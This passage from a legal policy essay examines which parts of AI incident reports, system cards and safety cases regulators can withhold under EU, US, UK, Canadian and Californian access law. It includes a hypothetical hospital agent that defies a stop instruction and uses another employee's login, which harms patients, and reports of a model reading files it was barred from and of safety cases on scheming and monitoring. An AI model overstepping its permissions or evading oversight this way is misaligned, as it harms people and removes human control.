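Paragraph 3 deals mainly with police, border and asylum authorities. If disclosure would endanger public or national security, regulators may not disclose confidential information they have exchanged about these authorities' high-risk systems without first consulting the regulator that supplied it and the authority using the system. If such an authority built the system itself, the technical documentation stays on its premises. The regulator can inspect it or take a copy, but only staff with a security clearance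 may read it.

Article 78(4) preserves the authorities' duties to exchange information and issue warnings, so the article does not stop a regulator from telling the public about a dangerous system. Paragraph 5 lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. An American or British agency could therefore receive an incident report that is withheld from the European public.

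Article 78 protects confidential information rather than whole documents, so it does not cover a test score that a developer has already published. California's exemption for incident reports covers the whole report.

### Exemptions and general presumptions

The Commission cannot refuse an access request simply by citing Article 78 of the AI Act. It must rely on an exemption in Article 4 of Regulation 1049/2001, though Article 78 will influence how it interprets the exemptions. In Breyer's case, the General Court took the same approach to the secrecy provisions in the research rules.

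The commercial exemption is the obvious ground for withholding a Model Report. The EU courts apply it only if release would seriously undermine a company's commercial interests, for example by revealing its strategy or expertise. The risk must be reasonably foreseeable and more than hypothetical. The report's development plans for the next six months would easily meet that test.

A separate exemption protects the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, which would matter if the AI Office suspected a breach. Another protects decisions that an institution has not yet made, if disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making. None of the three exemptions applies if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The public security exemption applies regardless of that interest, and it would cover prompts that had led a model to give weapons instructions.

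Normally the Commission has to apply these exemptions to each document and release whatever they do not cover. But a "general presumption" allows it to refuse a whole class of documents without reading each one. The requester must then show that a particular document falls outside the presumption, or that the public interest overrides it. If the presumption holds, the Commission does not have to release any part of the document.

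The courts have accepted presumptions against disclosure for files such as those in competition, state aid and merger cases. They look for documents of the same kind, usually in the file of an open procedure that outside interference could damage. They also ask whether the law governing the procedure restricts access to the file. In competition cases, for example, only the parties and complainants may see certain documents. Without the presumption, a journalist would get more through an access request than the accused company's rivals can.

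### PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health

The closest judicial precedent comes from medicines regulation. PTC Therapeutics makes Translarna, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In July 2014 the company obtained a conditional licence, which regulators grant for a serious unmet need before full clinical data exist. A year later another pharmaceutical company asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for the main clinical study behind the licence.

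PTC insisted that the whole report was confidential and refused to propose redactions. The EMA made its own, deleting batch numbers, dates that might identify patients, the method for measuring the drug in the blood, and discussions with the American regulator about the trial's design, and decided to release the rest. PTC sued, and a judge suspended the release while the case continued.

The General Court (2018) ruled against PTC. It found no general presumption of confidentiality for clinical reports because the procedure had ended when the licence was granted, and because medicines law did not restrict access to the file to particular parties. Medicines law required the EMA to publish a public assessment and two other documents, but the court treated these as a minimum and did not infer that everything else was secret. It also held that the work of redacting a long report did not justify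 withholding it.

PTC also argued that the report would give rivals a "road map" to a licence of their own. The judges answered that the company had not shown that its methods, which followed official guidelines, were new. A rival would still have to run its own trials.

MSD Animal Health brought a parallel case over toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU Case C-178/18 P / Judgment*, 2020). PTC and MSD both appealed. Advocate General Hogan, who advised the Court of Justice on PTC's appeal, recommended presuming that clinical data are confidential (Kelly and Ewert, *Clinical Trial Data Are Presumptively Confidential, Opines EU Advocate General*, 2019).

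The Court of Justice did not follow him. *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), the Court's summary of both judgments, explains that an institution may rely on a general presumption but does not have to. The EMA was free to examine the reports individually, and it did. A company that objects to release must identify the harmful passages and explain the nature, purpose and scope of the data. It must do this before the agency decides, because the courts judge the decision on what the agency knew at the time. PTC had not done so, and the witness statements it produced later did not help.

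The Court of Justice held that the EMA did not have to presume secrecy, but left open whether it could. The subtitle of a 2021 case note, *We Can Only Presume*, describes the relationship between commercial interests and general presumptions as "shrouded in mist".

### Whether a safety report is like a clinical report

A requester would argue that a Model Report serves the same purpose as a clinical study, since each describes how a company tested a product that people now use, and each exists because the law requires evidence of safety. Much AI testing relies on published benchmarks, so a developer would often struggle to show that its methods were new. The Code's public summary also resembles the EMA's published assessment, and publishing that assessment did not make the underlying study secret.

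A developer would reply that medicines law expressly applies Regulation 1049/2001 to the EMA's documents, while the AI Act has no such clause and has confidentiality rules in Article 78. It would add that the EMA's procedure ended with a licence, whereas the AI Office never licenses a model and supervises it for as long as it is on the market. A drug company also keeps its market protection after its data are released. Translarna had ten years of exclusivity, but a rival could copy a training technique as soon as it read about it.

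The argument from Article 78 is the weakest of these, because the access regulation applies to every document the Commission holds, whether or not another law says so. The argument from constant supervision is stronger, but the EMA also monitors medicines after licensing them, and PTC failed to persuade the court that its conditional licence kept the procedure open. The lack of exclusivity is a real difference and a good reason to withhold a description of a new training method, but it does not explain why a rival would gain from learning how often the model helped testers plan an attack.

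AI reports also carry a danger that clinical studies mostly lack, because someone could use a list of successful attacks on a model's safeguards to repeat them. Institutions can use the public security exemption to withhold such passages one by one, though this might remove a good deal of text from a report with many sample transcripts.

The Omnibus gives the Commission a stronger argument for withholding its investigation files. When the AI Office proceeds against a company over an AI system under its supervision, the company gets negotiated access to the file, but not to confidential information or officials' internal documents. The AI Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act. These rules closely resemble the competition rules that led the Court of Justice to accept a presumption against disclosure, and a court might well accept one here while an investigation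 is open. They do not cover routine Model Reports, for which PTC's case seems the better guide. The AI Office must publish its decisions that find a breach or make a company's promises binding, including the company's name, any penalty and the main content.

### The Commission's refusal to release X's risk report

There seems to be no published decision yet on a request for a Model Report. The best indication of how the Commission would respond is its handling of a risk report by the social media platform X. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, send the Commission a report and later publish it, with redactions if necessary.

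The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) concerns X's first report, sent on 14 September 2023. A journalist asked the Commission for the report two weeks later. The Commission refused in November, citing X's commercial interests, and opened an investigation into X in December. When it confirmed the refusal in June 2024, it also cited that investigation and claimed a general presumption against disclosure covering the whole report.

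The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found that the presumption was unreasonable because the law required X to publish the report whether or not an investigation was under way. By then X had published a redacted version, so in November 2025 she recommended that the Commission examine the redacted parts individually.

The Commission refused again. It argued that the report belonged to its investigation file, and that releasing it before X published it would take away X's right to redact it. It also said that if X did not answer a consultation, officials would have to assess highly sensitive information themselves. It described the wish to scrutinise a platform's compliance as a private interest. On 7 May 2026 the Ombudsman closed the case with a finding of maladministration, which does not bind the Commission.

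Her answers would also apply to AI reports. She wrote that if officials could refuse access because a company might not reply, they could never release a document written by an outsider. Institutions must make their own assessment even when the company responds. She also doubted that disclosure would damage trust between regulator and platform, since the law obliges platforms to cooperate and the Commission can fine them. Article 55 puts developers of the most capable models in the same position, although the Code is voluntary.

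She also rejected the claim that the interest was private, writing that the pace of new AI tools creates a "growing and important public interest" in timely information about platforms' risks. Her position is more generous to requesters than the General Court's was in Breyer's case. One request for X's report, *X's DSA risk assessment*, made the same point by comparing the report to a health inspector's report on a restaurant.

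The comparison with AI is limited because the Ombudsman relied heavily on the platforms' duty to publish the report itself, while the Code calls only for a published summary, and only in some cases. The Commission could therefore argue that developers expect more secrecy than platforms do.

In other cases, the Ombudsman has reached different conclusions about the public interest. She accepted the Commission's refusal to release a company's documents about a raw materials project, because the information in them about environmental effects was not enough to override the company's commercial interests. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudsman regrets Commission approach to access to documents request* describes a case with the opposite result. It concerned the Commission's meetings with Thorn, which sells tools for detecting child abuse images, while officials were preparing a law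 on the subject. The Ombudsman held that the public should be able to see how Thorn's input had shaped the proposal. By that reasoning, developers' messages to the AI Office about the Code itself may be easier to obtain than their safety reports.

Delay also helps the Commission. No investigation of X was open when the journalist asked for the report, but one had been opened by the time the Commission finished its review. The European Parliament's *Report on public access to documents* cites an Ombudsman inquiry that found systemic and significant delays in such reviews. Under the access regulation, a requester may treat a missed deadline as a refusal and go straight to the General Court. The court's judgment would bind the Commission, unlike the Ombudsman's finding.

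## Which parts of a system card, an incident report and a safety case can be withheld

No court seems to have ruled yet on a request for a frontier developer's incident report, its safety case or the unpublished part of its system card. A requester has to apply the exemptions passage by passage, with some help from cases about crash narratives, drug trials and welfare software. The outcome depends mostly on what each passage contains.

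### What a safety case contains

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case argues for a main claim, for example that releasing an AI assistant does not significantly raise the risk of a biological attack. The developer divides this into smaller claims, supports each with evidence such as test results, and argues that together they establish the main one. The argument also rests on assumptions, for example about who will use the model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) says developers should also list their simplifications and explain why each is "true enough" for the decision. Its method includes looking for "defeaters", or reasons the argument might be wrong.

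*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose testers try to get past an AI model's safeguards. The developer estimates how much effort this takes and uses the estimate in a mathematical model of how far the safeguards deter misuse. It repeats the calculation after release as new threats appear. The conclusion depends on the assumption that real attackers resemble the testers.

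Some of those researchers work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Safety Cases* lists five publications on the subject from December 2024 to June 2025. The first was a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes this "inability" case from a "control" case, which relies on measures to contain the model. The difference matters to requesters because an inability case consists largely of test scores, while a control case has to describe the safeguards.

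Anthropic publishes something close to a safety case. The sabotage section of its February *Risk Report* (2026) rests on four numbered claims, and the August edition has eight. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), the most important of the eight is that the models probably cannot misbehave without Anthropic noticing. Several other claims depend on it, because Anthropic treats the lack of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is little of it. A reader can find that weak point without seeing any confidential data. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports important problems in Google DeepMind's published argument that a model could not secretly pursue its own goals, which the reviewers found with little contact with the company.

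Most safety cases are harder to find. Barrett and colleagues note that developers do not supply them to the businesses that build on their models. Feakins and colleagues write that AI developers tend to write the case after building the system, whereas engineers in older industries start it during design and update it until the system is retired. A requester should therefore ask for every version an agency holds.

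### What a current system card publishes

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, is dated 1 September and is more than 200 pages long. It includes several findings that are unflattering to Anthropic. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that the company treats as notable. It followed instructions to assert falsehoods more often than other recent Claude models did. During outside testing, it exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not meant to reach. Anthropic rated that incident as low severity.

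By contrast, Anthropic describes the training data in one paragraph as "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It disclosed as little about the previous generation. *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. Anthropic has sometimes said more elsewhere. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the university's index of developers' openness, the company also mentions licensed data, human annotators and data from its own products. It could not claim those facts as confidential after that.

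OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a public change log. Six days after publication, OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had written after training the model and how one of them related to the Hugging Face breach. If a government tester received a draft before release, readers might learn more from the differences between the draft and the published card than from either text alone.

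In the Washington Post's case over Tesla crash data, the court looked at each company's own disclosure practice. So under the US commercial exemption, a developer that publishes its virology scores has a weaker claim to withhold similar ones than a developer that publishes nothing.

### One incident report in five hands

After Anthropic disclosed three incidents from its own testing in the summer of 2026, the office of Rep. Casar of Texas sent the company questions it had not fully answered. The office asked which models and dates the company's review of 141,006 test runs covered, what prompts the models had received, and how one model had tried to obtain money. Even if an official report included this information, the public might not see any of it.

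Suppose a developer called Larkfield sells a model, Larkfield 3, that hospitals use as an agent to schedule medicines. A pharmacist tells the agent to stop changing a ward's insulin schedule and removes its permission to do so. The agent finds another employee's saved login and uses it to keep changing the schedule, and two patients need treatment after receiving the wrong dose. Larkfield sends the same full report, marked confidential, to five public bodies and does not announce the incident. Japan's AI Safety Institute also sends each body, in confidence, the results of its earlier tests on the model, and officials file them with the report.

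The table gives the probable answer to a request for each part. A dagger marks an answer that depends on a point no court has settled.

| Part | California's emergency services office | US federal agency with no special statute | UK department | European Commission | Canadian department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date and model name | Withheld: SB 53 | Released | Released | Released† | Released |
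| Plain description | Withheld: SB 53 | Uncertain: Exemption 4† | Released in part: section 41 | Released in part: Article 4(2)† | Uncertain: section 20(1)(b) and the override in 20(6) |
| Users' conversations | Withheld: SB 53 | Withheld: Exemption 6 | Withheld: section 40(2) | Withheld: Article 4(1)(b) | Withheld: section 19 |
| Cause | Withheld: SB 53 | Mostly withheld: Exemption 4† | Outline released: sections 41 and 43 | Outline released: Article 4(2)† | Mostly withheld: section 20(1)(b) |
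| Security weaknesses still open | Withheld: SB 53 | Withheld: Exemption 4† | Withheld: section 31 | Withheld: Article 4(1)(a) | Withheld: section 16(2) |
| Customers affected | Withheld: SB 53 | Number released, names withheld: Exemption 4 | Number released, names uncertain: sections 41 and 43 | Number released, names withheld: Article 4(2)† | Number released, names withheld: section 20(1)(b) |
| Japanese test results | Uncertain: general balancing exemption† | Uncertain: Exemption 1 or 4† | Uncertain: section 27 | Probably withheld: Article 4(1)(a) | Withheld: section 13 |
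| Corrective steps | Withheld: SB 53 | Released in part: Exemption 4† | Released in part: sections 41 and 43 | Released in part: Article 4(2)† | Released in part: section 20(1)(b) |

In the Californian column, SB 53 exempts the whole report from disclosure because a loss of control that injures someone is a critical safety incident. No court has interpreted that exemption, but its wording leaves little doubt that it covers the seven parts Larkfield wrote. In practice the state would probably hold less than those seven parts, since the law requires so little detail.

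In the other four places, Larkfield could hardly object to releasing the date and the name of a model already on sale. It could more plausibly claim that an unreleased model's name is secret. The European answers are marked with a dagger because the Commission might claim a general presumption against disclosure for the whole file, particularly if the AI Office had opened an investigation.

The laws differ most over the plain description. An American agency could easily show that a description of a product's safety record is commercial and that Larkfield kept it private. The outcome then depends on whether the agency must also foresee harm to Larkfield's business, though the judge who required such harm in the Tesla case still let the regulator withhold the crash narratives. A British department that relied on section 41 might fail, because patients' safety is a strong public interest defence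 to a breach of confidence. A Canadian department could withhold the description without proving harm, or release it under the public safety override. Outside California, Larkfield could no longer call facts confidential once it had published them in its own statement.

Officials would withhold the staff's messages to the agent, which mention patients by name and condition. They could treat the log of the agent's actions separately, because a line recording that the agent opened the schedule with someone else's login reveals nothing about a patient once they delete the names. Larkfield might still claim that the line is commercial information.

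Larkfield blames training that rewarded finishing tasks more than obeying a stop instruction. A rival would gain little from this general explanation because the problem is familiar in the field. A rival could gain more from the reward settings themselves, so the case for withholding them is stronger. If officials investigated and reached their own view of the cause, the commercial exemptions would mostly not apply to that view. In *Canada Packers v. Canada* (1988), the Federal Court of Appeal ordered the release of meat inspection reports, partly because the company had not supplied the inspectors' observations.

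Every regime would keep unfixed weaknesses secret, but American law does so less directly. British officials can rely on the prevention of crime, European ones on public security, and Canadian ones on a clause that mentions the vulnerability of computer systems. FOIA has no equivalent for an unclassified weakness. Agencies used to withhold such material under Exemption 2, which covers internal personnel rules, until the Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about maps of explosives stores. The agency would have to use Exemption 4, which protects Larkfield's business and not the patients, unless it had compiled the report for law enforcement or Larkfield had shared the details under the Cybersecurity Act of 2015.

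A count of affected hospitals reveals little. Their names form a customer list, but a requester in Britain could avoid a dispute over releasing it by asking the hospitals directly, since NHS trusts are subject to the Freedom of Information Act. The requester could ask each trust whether it used Larkfield 3 and whether anyone was hurt.

The intergovernmental exemptions apply to the Japanese results much as they do to a test report that Britain shares with its allies. An American agency that had not classified the results might also try Exemption 4, because courts have accepted foreign government agencies as "persons" whose commercial information it protects. In California, SB 53's exemption would not cover results received directly from the Japanese government, because they are not a developer's report. If Larkfield had instead obtained the results and attached them to its own report, SB 53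 would exempt them from disclosure in California, but Canada's section 13 would not apply because no government had supplied them.

Larkfield would probably be glad for people to read most of the corrective steps. It could still defend withholding a detailed description of a new safeguard, but not a step it had already announced to every customer without their promise to keep it secret.

The form of the report will affect all of these answers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that companies file separate initial, follow-up and final reports, linked by an identification number, and mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. A requester who obtained all three could see whether Larkfield had changed its explanation.

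### The unpublished parts of a system card and a safety case

California would normally hold neither document in full, because SB 53 leaves the unredacted text with the developer. The other four jurisdictions could hold a copy if the company gave one to a testing institute or the AI Office. The exemptions are the same as in Larkfield's case.

| Part | Probable answer | What the answer turns on |
|---|---|---|
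| **System card** | | |
| Full results behind the published scores | Mostly released in the UK and EU; uncertain in the US and Canada† | Whether the company must prove harm |
| Prompts that produced dangerous answers | Withheld | Security or crime; in the US, Exemption 1 or 4 |
| Outside evaluator's report | Released in part† | The evaluator's and developer's claims to confidentiality |
| Architecture, training data and methods | Withheld | Commercial exemptions |
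| **Safety case** | | |
| Main claim and outline of the argument | Mostly released† | Whether the company has published a similar argument |
| Test evidence | Same as for the system card | Same as for the system card |
| Assumptions and known doubts | Uncertain† | Whether they would help a rival or an attacker |
| Design of the safeguards | Withheld | Commercial and security exemptions |
| Officials' own assessment | Released in part | Exemptions for internal advice |

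The record of doubts in a safety case is the entry most worth contesting. A rival gains nothing from learning that a developer is unsure whether its testers resemble real attackers, but an attacker could use a note that a filter misses requests in a certain language. Officials should be able to release the first and withhold the second. Developers will argue that they would record fewer doubts if the public could read them. A British tribunal rejected a similar claim by the welfare department about its own assessments, but the objection is serious where the safety case is voluntary, because no regulator can compel a company to list doubts it has kept to itself.

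Anthropic's practice suggests that little of such a document is sensitive. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read a version of Anthropic's February report that included five passages left out of the public version, which runs to about 100 pages. Companies write more guardedly when they intend to publish, so a safety case meant only for a regulator would probably need more deletions. Even so, so few omissions in a report of that length make it hard to believe an agency that says it cannot separate any releasable text from the exempt text.

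### Which claims weaken with time

Claims for withholding information on security grounds can lapse fastest. Once Larkfield changes how its agent stores logins, a description of the old method helps nobody attack the hospitals. But another company's agent may have the same flaw, and nobody can recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. A method of evading Fable 5's filters could also stay useful after Anthropic retired that model, because the company designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges.

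Test scores lose commercial value when a better model appears, often within months, but training methods keep theirs longer. In its August risk report, Anthropic draws conclusions about its newest models partly from older ones because it trained them in similar ways. This suggests that an old training method could still interest a competitor, and that an old model's failures remain relevant to the public.

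The time limits in these laws are far too long to help requesters. FOIA ends the privilege for internal deliberations after 25 years. EU exemptions generally last for up to 30 years, and the commercial one can continue beyond that. A requester therefore has to apply again when circumstances change and explain what changed, such as the company fixing the flaw, withdrawing the model or publishing the result. That argument is strong wherever officials must predict harm, but weaker against Canada's section 20(1)(b), which requires only that the information still be confidential. It has no effect under SB 53. Privacy claims barely weaken while the people concerned are alive.

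### Between full release and full secrecy

**Delayed release.** A company can describe a serious failure after repairing it, as Anthropic did in August 2026 when it disclosed that its filters against biological weapons requests had not run on its contractors' platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Around 50,000 people had access and exchanged some 133 million messages with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic said it published partly so that other developers would look for the same gap.

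If disclosure waits for a repair, the company controls when it happens. A slow developer would get a longer period of secrecy, and hospitals would go on using the product without knowing about the flaw. A fixed deadline removes that advantage. Security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days before they publish a flaw. A regulator could set a similar deadline for the flaw and publish the date, the product and the injuries immediately. It would need the power to extend the deadline for flaws that nobody can repair.

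**Summaries with a reason for each redaction.** SB 53 already requires developers to justify their redactions as far as secrecy allows. Without such a rule, readers may learn very little about what was withheld. In its February risk report, Anthropic removed both the title and the text of one appendix. In another report, it gives two general grounds for redaction, which are the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity where disclosure would bring no matching public benefit.

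A reason for withholding that is specific enough to check may reveal the secret, so companies will tend to use stock phrases. The best remedy is to have an outsider read the full text. For Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), METR received every redacted passage, and Anthropic asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. But a reviewer's opinion alone cannot force a company to publish. Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model review the August report, and its review criticized the company for redacting one incident completely when it could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic published the objection and called the review's criticisms fair, but did not disclose the incident. A regulator or information commissioner would need the power to order publication of the more abstract account.

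**Access for vetted researchers.** *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to researchers who need to reproduce an incident, and to courts. Access-to-information law cannot easily do this, because in most systems a release to one requester is a release to everyone. The BOSCO judgment's suggestion of conditional access is an exception. A separate statute could provide different levels of access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for researchers who study very large platforms.

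Critics can fairly say that this replaces public access with trust in a few specialists, whom the companies may choose and who may want to be invited back. A statute could address much of this concern by letting a public body choose the researchers and guaranteeing their right to publish conclusions. Readers could better judge the findings if researchers indicated, as METR does, where they rest on non-public evidence. Researchers can still examine only what they know exists. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends whistleblower protection as a partial remedy for trade secrecy.

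Under New York's renewal bill, companies' secrecy claims would expire unless the companies reasserted them every three years. Under any such rule, companies could renew every claim with a form letter, and a developer that expected its secrets to come out later might write a less detailed report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where worries about intellectual property led to under-reporting.

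A legislature could deal with form letters by requiring a current reason for withholding each passage. Reports with too little detail are a harder problem. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points to EU aviation law, which combines a duty to report with fair treatment of the person reporting and the removal of identifying details. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a proposal for India, would also conceal the reporting organisation. That might suit a telecoms industry with many suppliers, but the patients in Larkfield's hospitals need to know which product was involved. It might be better to name the developer and the model from the first day, let confidentiality claims over test results lapse after a year or two, and allow much longer for training methods.
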